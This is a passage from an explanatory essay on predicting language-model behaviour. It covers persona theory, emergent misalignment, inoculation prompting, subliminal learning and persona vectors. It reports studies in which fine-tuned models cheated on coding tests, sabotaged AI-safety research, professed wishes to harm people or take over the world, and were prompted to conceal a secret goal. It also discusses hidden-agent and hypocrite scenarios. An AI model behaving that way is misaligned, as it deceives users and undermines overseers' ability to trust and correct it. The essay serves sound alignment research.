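The later models' failures were also harder to notice. When GPT-3 couldn't answer a question, it often wrote something that was plainly not an answer, whereas models with further training tended to write a plausible wrong answer. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. They were reasonably reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, since anyone can check whether an anagram uses the right letters.

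These models are now several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or reason at length, so their error rates are weak evidence about the assistants of 2026. Even with newer models, one good result may be a poor guide to the next. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. Participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey saw a single answer, which was only one of those the model could have given.

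### Choices with no right answer

Whether a model will answer correctly depends partly on its abilities. Folk psychology ought to do better at predicting choices that depend on what someone wants. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices for small amounts of real money (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2025). The participants then forecast the average choice of an AI chatbot acting on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for each forecast within 10% of the actual average. They didn't know the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

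| Choice | People's own average | Their forecast for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| How many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| A guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

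(In this prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns ten tokens more by not cooperating, but both players earn more if they both cooperate.)

For all nine choices, the average forecast was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this with

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

where P is the average forecast, Y is the model's average choice and X is the average human choice. It is 1 if the forecast matches the model and 0 if it matches people. For giving away 100 tokens, the forecast was 17.3 tokens from GPT-4o's average and 4.4 from the human average, so the accuracy is 1 − 17.3/21.7, or about 0.20. That was the highest of the nine, and the lowest was 0.08. The measure is slightly generous, because it uses only distances. In the bet at 35%, people expected GPT-4o to risk more than they did, and it actually risked far less, but the formula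 still gives 0.15.

People also expected the model to share their tastes. For every ten extra tokens someone gave the stranger, their forecast for GPT-4o rose by about three and a half. The same thing happened with a gift out of 200 tokens, a choice they had never made themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Those with more experience of AI didn't forecast any better. That isn't very surprising, since using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't show what it would do in a prisoner's dilemma, and the experiment gave no feedback.

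In a follow-up that September, another 300 people forecast the choices of other participants. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as before, but their average forecasts were much more accurate. They expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens, and the true figure was 20. For the guessing game, the forecast and the true figure were both about 49. Assuming that others were like themselves led to only small errors because the other participants were similar to them, but the same assumption about GPT-4o led to large errors.

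Someone who assumed that GPT-4o cared only about money would have been nearly right about the prisoner's dilemma, but wrong to expect it to give the stranger nothing. Guessing that an assistant always splits money evenly would have earned the bonus in all three of the simple giving problems, where GPT-4o's averages were 49 out of 100, 96 out of 200 and 143 out of 300, though this is easy to say with the results in hand. Judging by the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people may also expect language models in general to be more cooperative than GPT-4o was here.

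The researchers made GPT-4o choose immediately, without any written reasoning, and a model that reasons first might choose differently. He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect, but they think people's tendency to project their own tastes will last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the model does. If a generous person and a mean one forecast the same model's choice and each leans towards their own preference, at least one must be wrong.

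He and colleagues also show mathematically how such misjudgements can leave users worse off when a model improves. Suppose Ana has to decide how much to give to a charity and is too busy to research it. If she gives her usual amount, she will be about £10 away from what she would have chosen with full information. An assistant would be £22 away, but she thinks its error is half that, £11, so she decides for herself. A new version would be £18 away. She thinks it would be £9 away and lets it decide, so her donation is now £8 further from the ideal amount than when the assistant was less accurate. As in the calculus example, the harm comes from what the user does with the better model.

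### Inferring what a model believes

All of these forecasters relied on intuition and had seen at most one answer from the model. An observer could instead ask the model many questions, estimate its beliefs from some of the answers, and use that estimate to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra.

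The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case describes a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, such as a 70-year-old man with neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. Each case in the second domain describes a player in Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly belong to the werewolves' team and the others try to identify them. Each case in the third describes a social science experiment, and the model has to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average.

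They asked 16 questions about every case. Three of these ask how likely something is, for instance that the patient has the disease, and the other 13 ask for a decision. One of the decisions is simply whether to screen the patient. The rest come in groups of three that ought to have the same answer:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening.
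- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs of screening, so someone who believes the probability is 30% and wants the best average result should say yes all three times.

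Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly the model believes that the patient is ill. They don't know z and have to infer it. If a model recommends screening when the threshold is 20% but not when it is 33.3%, then z is probably somewhere in between. Because a model may answer differently next time, the method treats each answer as uncertain evidence and combines them with Bayes' rule:

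P(z | answers) ∝ P(z) × P(answer 1 | z) × P(answer 2 | z) × …

To predict a decision, they then compare z with the threshold t that the instructions imply:

logit Pr(act) = a + b[logit(z) − logit(t)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the formula, a is the model's general tendency to act or not to act, and b is how strongly the model responds to the difference between its belief and the threshold.

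The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. If a = 0, b = 3 and z = 0.6, the model's belief of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. When t is 1/3, the threshold odds are 0.5 to 1, so the model's odds are three times the threshold. Cubing this ratio (b = 3) gives odds of acting of 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. When t is 0.75, the threshold odds are 3 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2, its cube is 1/8, and the probability of acting is about 0.11. The thresholds in the experiment went from 5% to 33.3%, so this case is only an illustration. With b = 1, the two probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.33, and a very large b would make the model act as if it were following a strict rule.

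### Weak and strong models

For their main results, Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate curve to each question using most of the cases, then tested the method on the rest. They inferred z from the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, and inferred it from the decisions to predict the answers to the probability questions. One measure was how often the method correctly ranked two cases in which a model gave different answers, where chance would be 50%. The method ranked about 80% to 95% of these pairs correctly for the most capable models. It did much worse for the weakest models because their decisions were only loosely related to z.

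The formula with t allows a harder test. An observer can fit a and b on questions about thresholds and costs, then predict how the model will respond to bets, or fit them on questions about kidney disease and werewolves, then predict its decisions about social science. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even when both the wording and the domain were new, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

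This is partly because the wording of a question affected weak models more, as it did GPT-3. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a person who dislikes gambling might do the same, but an observer who doesn't know about it will make mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra showed hardly any difference, and its decisions changed close to the thresholds in the instructions.

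For the best models, asking the model for a probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. This may be less remarkable than it sounds, because every prompt told the model to give its reasoning first. A capable model may well write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and answer accordingly. If so, the method amounts to predicting that the model will make about the same estimate again and apply the rule correctly, though weak models can fail at either step.

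A model's estimate can vary from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief inferred from one conversation therefore usually helps predict a model's answers in another, but it tends to predict answers within the same conversation better.

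The results also leave out some of the least predictable behaviour. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if their software could read all 16 answers. This rule made little difference for most models, but it excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. A forecast that the model will vote to eliminate Jamie fails if the model's answer is neither yes nor no.

### Why intuition can fail where the formula works

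People predict language models badly, while one number and a simple formula predict them well, but the forecasts are of different things. Vafa and colleagues' participants saw a model's result on one question and predicted whether it would be right about another, often in a different subject. Smolin and Wilder's method predicts whether several answers about the same patient will be consistent, and it doesn't matter if they are right. If a model gives a high probability that a healthy man has kidney disease, it will recommend screening him, and the method will predict this correctly.

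The observer also has far more evidence, including hundreds of the model's earlier answers and at least three about the case in question. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask people to make the same forecasts, but some of them would be easy. Anyone who knows that a model has put the chance of disease at 60%, and that it has been told to screen above 33.3%, will expect it to screen. People's intuitions may be much better than the surveys suggest when they can see the relevant answers.

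The formula doesn't rely on human psychology either. Like Dennett's intentional stance, it assumes that the model acts fairly sensibly on what it believes, and it leaves out pride, habit and embarrassment. It might fit people less well than it fits GPT-5.6 Terra, because people are also sensitive to wording and often dislike bets. Its success is evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting these models, which doesn't mean they are like us. Smolin and Wilder themselves warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do.

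The experiment also removes much of what makes folk psychology difficult. In most of the decisions, the instructions state the model's goal, so the observer doesn't have to guess it. Participants in the study by He and colleagues did have to guess the goal, and their mistakes came from guessing wrong. The method also doesn't explain where a belief comes from. A reader of the story about Sean and his book can work out what Sean believes from what he saw, before he says or does anything. Smolin and Wilder's observer can work out what the model believes only after it has answered something about the patient.

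The method has been tried only where the unknown is a single yes-or-no fact and the model makes one decision at a time. Smolin and Wilder's predictions did not improve when they used two hidden numbers instead of one, but that is to be expected when all 16 questions are about the same fact. If a woman asks an assistant how to tell her father that she is selling his house, its reply may depend on its estimates of whether he will be angry, how ill he is and whether she has already made up her mind. An observer would need a number for each of these, and even then the formula would give only the probability of a choice between fixed options, which is of little help in predicting a written reply.

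## Predicting how training will change a model

Smolin and Wilder's observer studies a model that stays the same from one question to the next. But developers keep training their models, and they want to predict how a new set of examples will affect an assistant's behaviour in general. Parents have a similar problem. A boy whose parents laugh when he insults his uncle may learn to be funny or to be rude.

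Marks and colleagues think human psychology can also help predict how training will change a model. Under their theory, the persona selection model, a forecaster looks at a training example and asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should then make the assistant more like that character.

### Training examples as evidence

The theory starts from the distinction between a model and the characters it writes, which include fictional robots and real chatbots as well as people. If a developer has a base model continue a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the text leaves a lot open about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. In the theory, further training acts as evidence about who the assistant is. Marks and colleagues describe this as updating a probability distribution over characters, which means applying Bayes'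 rule:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character, request)

Suppose the assistant can be only one of two characters, a malicious one with a probability of 0.01 or a careful one with a probability of 0.99. When a user asks for an ordinary program, the malicious character writes insecure code half the time and the careful one does so once in a thousand times. If a training example shows the assistant writing insecure code, the probability that it is malicious becomes

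(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.00599 ≈ 0.83

Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to show a class what it looks like, and that both characters would comply 90% of the time. The 0.9 appears in every term and cancels out, so the probability stays at 0.01. The same code is evidence about which character wrote it only when the user didn't ask for it to be insecure.

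These numbers are invented, and a single example in real training changes a model much less. Experiments with insecure code have used thousands of examples. But the calculation shows that a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely one character is than another to give the answer.

Training leaves a range of possible characters, and the conversation can narrow it further. For example, if a prompt contains many dialogues in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests, a model that would normally refuse may agree too. On this theory, the dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

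A model can also learn how the assistant behaves from statements about it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin.

Under the theory, a model can learn skills in later training that no character in its original text would have had, such as the exact format for operating a piece of software. The character can also disappear. When users asked one assistant to repeat a word such as "company" over and over, it eventually began producing text that resembled its training data. A helpful person would more likely have stopped, so nobody could have predicted this by thinking about how such a person would behave.

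### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in other areas.

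In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1. They asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted good values, and counted scores below 50 as misaligned. Training on insecure code or on examples of cheating at tasks produced misaligned answers, while training on similar examples without the bad behaviour did not. Misaligned answers became more common, but such models still give mostly harmless ones.

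Marks and colleagues report the same pattern in Claude. After learning in training to cheat on coding tasks, it sabotaged research on AI safety and expressed a desire for world domination. They explain these results by considering what kind of person would slip a flaw into someone's code without being asked. Such a person might be malicious, a saboteur or just sarcastic, and would be more likely than a careful programmer to talk about taking over the world.

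This explanation came after the fact. Emergent misalignment surprised many researchers and was one of the results that led people to take theories about characters more seriously. One critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know any better, so if the model had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said it had correctly learned to be a bad programmer.

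Suppose there is also a careless character. Before training, the assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious, a 19% chance of being careless and an 80% chance of being careful. The probability of writing insecure code without being asked is 50% for the malicious character, 10% for the careless one and 0.1% for the careful one.

| Character | Before the example | After the example |
|---|---|---|
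| Malicious | 1% | 20% |
| Careless | 19% | 77% |
| Careful | 80% | 3% |

The critic is right that the assistant is now most likely to be careless. But the chance that it is malicious has also risen, from 1% to 20%, and emergent misalignment only requires an increase. The training examples also didn't look much like ordinary mistakes, since the model usually had to fill in a few lines of a program and those lines always contained a flaw. So the theory favours the actual result, though nobody could have used it to predict how often the misaligned answers would appear.

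A later experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain both ways. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Hardly anyone today uses those names, so a forecaster who asked what kind of person would use them could have predicted the result. In another experiment, a model trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the murderous one from the first when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. A fan of the films might have guessed that too. But the theory in its present form dates from February 2026, after these results, and Marks and colleagues use them as support for it, not as tests of a forecast they had published.

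Tan and colleagues found a result that people would find harder to predict. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived malign intent in the answers. That is possible, because someone who claims to love out-of-tune recorder solos may be trying to annoy people. But most people would expect someone with odd taste in music to have odd taste in films, and few would expect them to be dangerous.

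Marks and colleagues do make some testable predictions. Suppose developers don't want an assistant to reveal its confidential instructions. They could train it to claim that it has none, or to reply that it can't discuss them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the assistant to give it will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

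### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If insecure code does damage because nobody asked for it, asking for it during training should prevent the damage. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers add an instruction requesting or describing the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to parents praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

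Betley and colleagues had already found a similar effect. Training on insecure code caused much less harm when the user wanted the code for educational purposes. In a different paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) stated the general hypothesis and tested it in four settings. They also expected an instruction to work better the more strongly it brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and measured this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

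| Model | What the training examples taught by accident | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | Write programs that pass the given test but fail otherwise | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Llama 3 8B | Rate restaurant reviews more highly if they mention ambience | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | Agree with the user's answer to a maths problem | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Write abusive replies on Reddit | 0.69 |

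In all four settings, suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of useful skills. In the first setting, every training example was a program that cheated. With two of the four instructions, Qwen wrote more correct programs after this training than before, apparently because it learned to follow requests and write proper code without learning to cheat.

Tan and colleagues studied behaviours ranging from harmless habits to emergent misalignment, using GPT-4.1 for most of their experiments. In one, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the model later answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it reliably answered in French. Similarly, telling the model in training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly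 reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating or odd tastes in music. An instruction about writing code that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect.

The researchers predicted the broad result correctly, which is better evidence than the explanation of emergent misalignment, though the earlier finding about educational requests had given them a strong hint. But characters may have little to do with it. Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how unexpected the training answers are. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on one changes the model little. This follows from how training works, so it applies equally to habits unrelated to character. For insecure code, the two explanations make much the same prediction, because we also learn little about a person from behaviour that everyone expected.

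The details were much less predictable from a human point of view. To stop Gemma from always agreeing with the user, Wichers and colleagues tried the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, although a person would probably think the two instructions mean the same thing. Tan and colleagues found that instructions mentioning malice worked better against emergent misalignment than those that only mentioned being evil. To their surprise, instructions about the security of the model's code could bring the misaligned answers back even after successful inoculation.

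The rule about choosing strong instructions also has exceptions. None of the instructions made Qwen cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think this is because Qwen was a base model and hadn't learned to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem in work on emergent misalignment. The instructions often failed to bring out either the specific bad behaviour or the general kind, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and chose one that told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Someone who thinks about school plays can guess that this kind of instruction might help, but would have to try several to find out which one does.

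### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, which is the hardest case for anyone trying to predict the effects of training by reading the examples. They gave one model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also became fonder of owls.

A human reader would think someone who loves owls is no more likely to write "412, 87, 609" than someone who doesn't. By Bayes' rule, those numbers should therefore not change the probability that the assistant loves owls. Checking the data more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't mention owls. The numbers might look equally innocent if the first model had a dangerous trait instead.

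Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on both models starting from the same network. Giving the first model its preference changes many of its parameters slightly, which affects the numbers it writes as well as its remarks about owls. If the second model has the same starting parameters, the easiest way to train it to imitate the numbers is to change those parameters in a similar direction, which also gives it the preference. A different network would need different changes to produce the same numbers, so it wouldn't pick up the preference in this way.

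A defender of the persona selection model could reply that, for this network, an assistant that loves owls is slightly more likely to produce these numbers. If it were only 0.1% more likely to produce each sequence, 5,000 sequences would multiply the odds that the assistant loves owls by 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 150. Bayes' rule might then still describe training, but someone relying on human psychology couldn't use it to predict the result, because they would have no way of knowing about the 0.1%.

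Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation prompting reduces subliminal learning too. If this holds up, mentioning the trait can matter even when the examples don't seem to contain it. But developers would have to know which trait to mention, and they can't work that out by looking at the numbers.

### Adding better characters

If training selects among characters a model already knows, developers could also change which characters it knows. Marks and colleagues worry that much of what models read about AI comes from stories in which AI turns against people. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and it seems unlikely that any later training would have rewarded this answer. They recommend adding stories about well-behaved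 AI to the training data, and cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which more text about well-behaved AI led to better-behaved assistants and more text about badly behaved AI led to worse ones.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), published six months after the theory, tested a similar idea by adding text about the desired character from the start of training. Before any fine-tuning, this made little difference. The model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a test of dangerous behaviour, its misalignment scores were 3.9 points lower on average. Most of the benefit appeared only after both models had been given the same kind of further training.

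This is roughly what one would expect if early training supplies the characters and later training picks one. A developer who tested the two models before fine-tuning might have concluded that the extra text was useless. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reach similar conclusions about early training from measurements inside models.

### What might be behind the character

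Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs programs but has no aims of its own. Only the assistant has goals, and a forecaster who understood it fully would be surprised only by the network's mistakes. At the other extreme, the network is an agent that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holding up a smiling mask. In an unusual situation, it might stop playing the assistant and do something no human-like character would do.

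Several possibilities lie in between. A human-like actor might be playing the assistant, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's actress plays Alice, and could distort the part for its own purposes. Or the network might be generating a story in which the assistant is sincerely helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. Researchers couldn't foresee that change by studying the assistant's character, because the assistant wouldn't be planning it.

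Another possibility is that training teaches the network to switch between characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to write as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever someone asks about the Olympics. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know who won, but the system as a whole is deceiving the user. A forecaster who had learned that this assistant never lies might wrongly predict that the system will tell users what it knows about the Olympics.

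If the network were a hidden agent, it might show some sign of its goals when it isn't playing the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. They take this as evidence against the more extreme versions of the hidden-agent hypothesis. The evidence is fairly weak, because an agent good at imitating text would presumably do the same, but the reply showed no sign of one.

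### The coin-flip test

Another experiment by Marks and colleagues shows the assistant's preferences appearing where they don't seem to belong. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Claude is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If tails, it is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it.

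The model is continuing the user's message here, not writing as the assistant, and the assistant's preference between the tasks has no effect on how a coin lands. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" only 1%. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 prompts, which paired five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes and put each task on both sides of the coin. A general preference for the word "heads" therefore can't explain the result. The assistant model gave much higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred, while the base model Anthropic made it from typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

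This is a problem for the view that an assistant is still just a predictor of text. Someone who imagined the user tossing a coin would have said 50%, which was right for the base model but badly wrong for the assistant. But we can't tell from this which of the other views is correct. The network might have preferences of its own that match the assistant's, or it might have learned that stories tend to go the way the assistant would like. The assistant's traits might also affect everything the network writes, including other characters' lines.

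The poisoning example may have a simpler explanation. Developers train models not to produce certain kinds of harmful text, and "tails" makes such text more likely to come next. A researcher could check this with two harmless tasks, one that Claude enjoys and one it finds tedious. If the coin still tended to land on the enjoyable task, avoiding harm couldn't be the whole explanation.

### The effect of more reinforcement learning

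Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can produce a system that pursues a goal without drawing on human characters. Neural networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, without training on human games. Asking what sort of character would make a move wouldn't be a sensible way to predict how these networks play.

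Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models may still behave like characters after this kind of training. The first is that later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence on this is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason is that training tends to reuse what is already there, much as evolution turned the same bones into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. A network that can already write as a person with goals needs only small changes to write as a helpful one.

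Both reasons weaken as training continues. An assistant that began as a human-like character could eventually stop resembling anyone in the text it first learned from. Marks and colleagues think this might happen if developers train models on work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. They say the theory didn't seem to become less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but this is their impression from working with the models, and they didn't measure it.

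*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a response to the theory, accepts it as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. When a model reasons at length, it may propose an answer, write "wait", try a different one and finally choose the best. Reinforcement learning makes it better at this, and character seems to affect only which options the model considers and which it chooses. If a baby is in the way of a robot fetching coffee, a kind character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea. This works because people have written a great deal about kindness to babies. No one has written from experience about how a kind superintelligence would choose between options that humans can't understand, so the model would have to extrapolate, and further training might not lead it to extrapolate as a person would.

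A commenter replied that nothing sudden has to happen when a model becomes superintelligent. Whatever motives earlier training had strengthened would probably persist, so developers could shape them beforehand. The commenter thought the greater danger was a character that only pretended to be good and stops pretending once it is powerful enough. Human psychology would still be useful in that case, since people have plenty of experience with hypocrites. But a good person and a convincing hypocrite would give nearly the same answers, so it would be hard to tell from the training examples which kind of character the model had learned.

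## What measurements inside models show

A network may produce the same answers for a good character as for a convincing hypocrite, but it may compute them differently. Researchers can record the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, look for a pattern that goes with a trait such as dishonesty, and change that pattern to see whether the output changes. If it does, the word for the trait refers to something in the network that affects what it writes.

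### Finding a trait as a direction

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for flattery, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Have the model answer the same questions many times, with instructions either to flatter the user or to be frank.
2. Average the activations over the flattering answers, and separately over the frank ones.
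3. Subtract the frank average from the flattering one. The difference is a direction, which shows how the activations shift when the model flatters.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers new questions, or subtract it, and see whether the answers become more or less flattering.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for frank ones. The direction is the difference between them, (3, 1). A new answer is scored by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results, so an answer with activations of (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. The flattering average scores 17 and the frank one 7, so the new answer is 70% of the way from frank to flattering.

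Researchers call the last step steering, and it helps show whether a direction affects the model's behaviour or only correlates with it. For example, flattering answers may also contain more exclamation marks, and the direction might only reflect those. If adding the direction makes the model praise a terrible poem, the direction has something to do with flattery. But a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so a careful experimenter also tries random directions of the same size.

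Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of this procedure, tested on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Software takes the name and description of a trait, writes the contrasting prompts, and computes the direction, which Anthropic calls a persona vector. Steering with the vector for "evil" made the models talk about unethical acts. The vector for sycophancy made them flatter the user, and the one for hallucination made them invent facts.

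Researchers can also use persona vectors to predict a model's behaviour. The "evil" vector was already active before a model began an evil answer, so an observer could have predicted the kind of answer. Anthropic also measured how strongly different training examples activated each vector, and this predicted fairly well which traits a model would acquire from them. Some of the examples would not have worried a human reader, such as answers to vague questions, which made a model trained on them hallucinate more. This makes sense in hindsight, since a model that answers without asking what the user meant has to make up the details.

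Adding a trait's vector during training can stop a model from acquiring that trait, for much the same reason that inoculation prompting works. If the researchers already supply the "evil", training pushes the model less in that direction. Subtracting the vector after training also reversed the unwanted change, but it made the models less capable.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why GPT-4o became malicious in general after training on insecure code, or on bad advice about something as narrow as car maintenance. They started from a change in behaviour, whereas the persona vector method starts from a trait that someone has already named.

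The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from some of GPT-4o's original training text. The researchers compared how active each feature was on a set of test questions before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making the model incoherent.

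They waited until this point to look at which texts activated these ten features. The most powerful feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including deliberately bad advice.

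This is some evidence against the critic who said that a model trained on insecure code might just as well have learned to be a careless programmer. But the search could have missed a feature for careless writing, even one that became much more active, because the researchers discarded features that didn't make GPT-4o malicious when used for steering. They partly addressed this by ranking features only by how much their activity changed on the training examples. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 out of 2.1 million, which shows that their activity increased a great deal. The other 96 may include some that fit the critic's explanation.

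Among the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. They had used some of the same misaligned models to find the feature, so this was not an independent test. Mixing good and bad training examples gave a more useful result. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when about 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive according to other tests.

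The label "evil" covered several tendencies. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering it with a satire feature caused factual errors. Models trained on cartoonishly bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and also had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction. Someone who had read the training examples might have guessed this, because advice never to see a doctor sounds like a joke.

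The misalignment was also surprisingly easy to remove. After training on 120 examples of secure code, a misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. This is more like an actor being given a different script than a villainous person reforming, which would probably take longer. However, some of the model's other bad behaviour lasted longer.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The paper also traced the features to documents in a sample of one million web pages from an open training collection, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that these characters come from human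 writing. Training a new model without such stories would be a stronger test.

### The Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how the usual assistant differs from the other characters a model can play. They chose 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and swarm, and tested them in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest for each role.

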